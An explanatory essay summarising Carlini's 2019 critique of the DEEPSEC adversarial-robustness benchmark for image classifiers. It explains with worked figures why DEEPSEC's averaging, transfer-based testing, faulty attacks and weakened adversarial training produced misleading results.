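Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. It was meant to solve the comparison problem by putting many attacks and defences into one framework. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, praised the aim but called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading".

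Scoring each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks was one of the most serious mistakes. Here are two invented defences, tested with three attacks on the same ten images.

| | Attack 1 breaks | Attack 2 breaks | Attack 3 breaks | Average accuracy | Share that survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | Image 10 | Image 10 | Images 1 to 9 | 63% | 0% |
| Defence B | Images 1 to 5 | Images 1 to 5 | Images 1 to 5 | 50% | 50% |

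A has the higher average accuracy, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image breaks all ten images. Even A's 10% accuracy under the strongest single attack is therefore too high, because its accuracy against this attacker is 0%. This is why Carlini and colleagues recommend combining results image by image. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC's averages favoured a defence called NAT, although earlier attacks had shown it to be less robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues in every norm tested.

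DEEPSEC also averaged across norms, weighting the infinity-norm 50%, the 2-norm 45% and the 0-norm 5%. The resulting score corresponds to an attacker who randomly picks a norm and then an attack, which no real attacker would do.

The framework also made its adversarial examples on an undefended model, instead of attacking the defended models directly, and tried only the successful ones on each defence. One attack, LLC, fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 model on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled an adversarially trained model. A stronger, iterated version called ILLC fooled the undefended model on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those fooled the adversarially trained one. ILLC therefore fooled the adversarially trained model with 163 images and LLC with about 52, even though LLC's percentage was more than twice as high.

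Some of the attacks were also faulty. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST at an ε of 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Sixteen runs of DEEPSEC's code averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so chance can't explain the gap. An MNIST attack also succeeded less often at an ε of 0.6 than at 0.2, which should have warned the developers that something was wrong. In an earlier draft, Carlini adds that the paper didn't report how many steps its gradient-based attacks used.

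DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training was too weak to be a fair test of the method. It used a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues recommended, mixed unaltered images into the training loss and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83. DEEPSEC concluded that a simpler form of adversarial training worked better.

Carlini accepts that DEEPSEC's results give some evidence about whether adversarial examples made on an undefended model also fool defended ones. But they don't support the paper's claim that all the defences were more or less effective, since most had no robustness to the best attacks known at the time. Ling and colleagues did release their code and models, which let Carlini find the errors.
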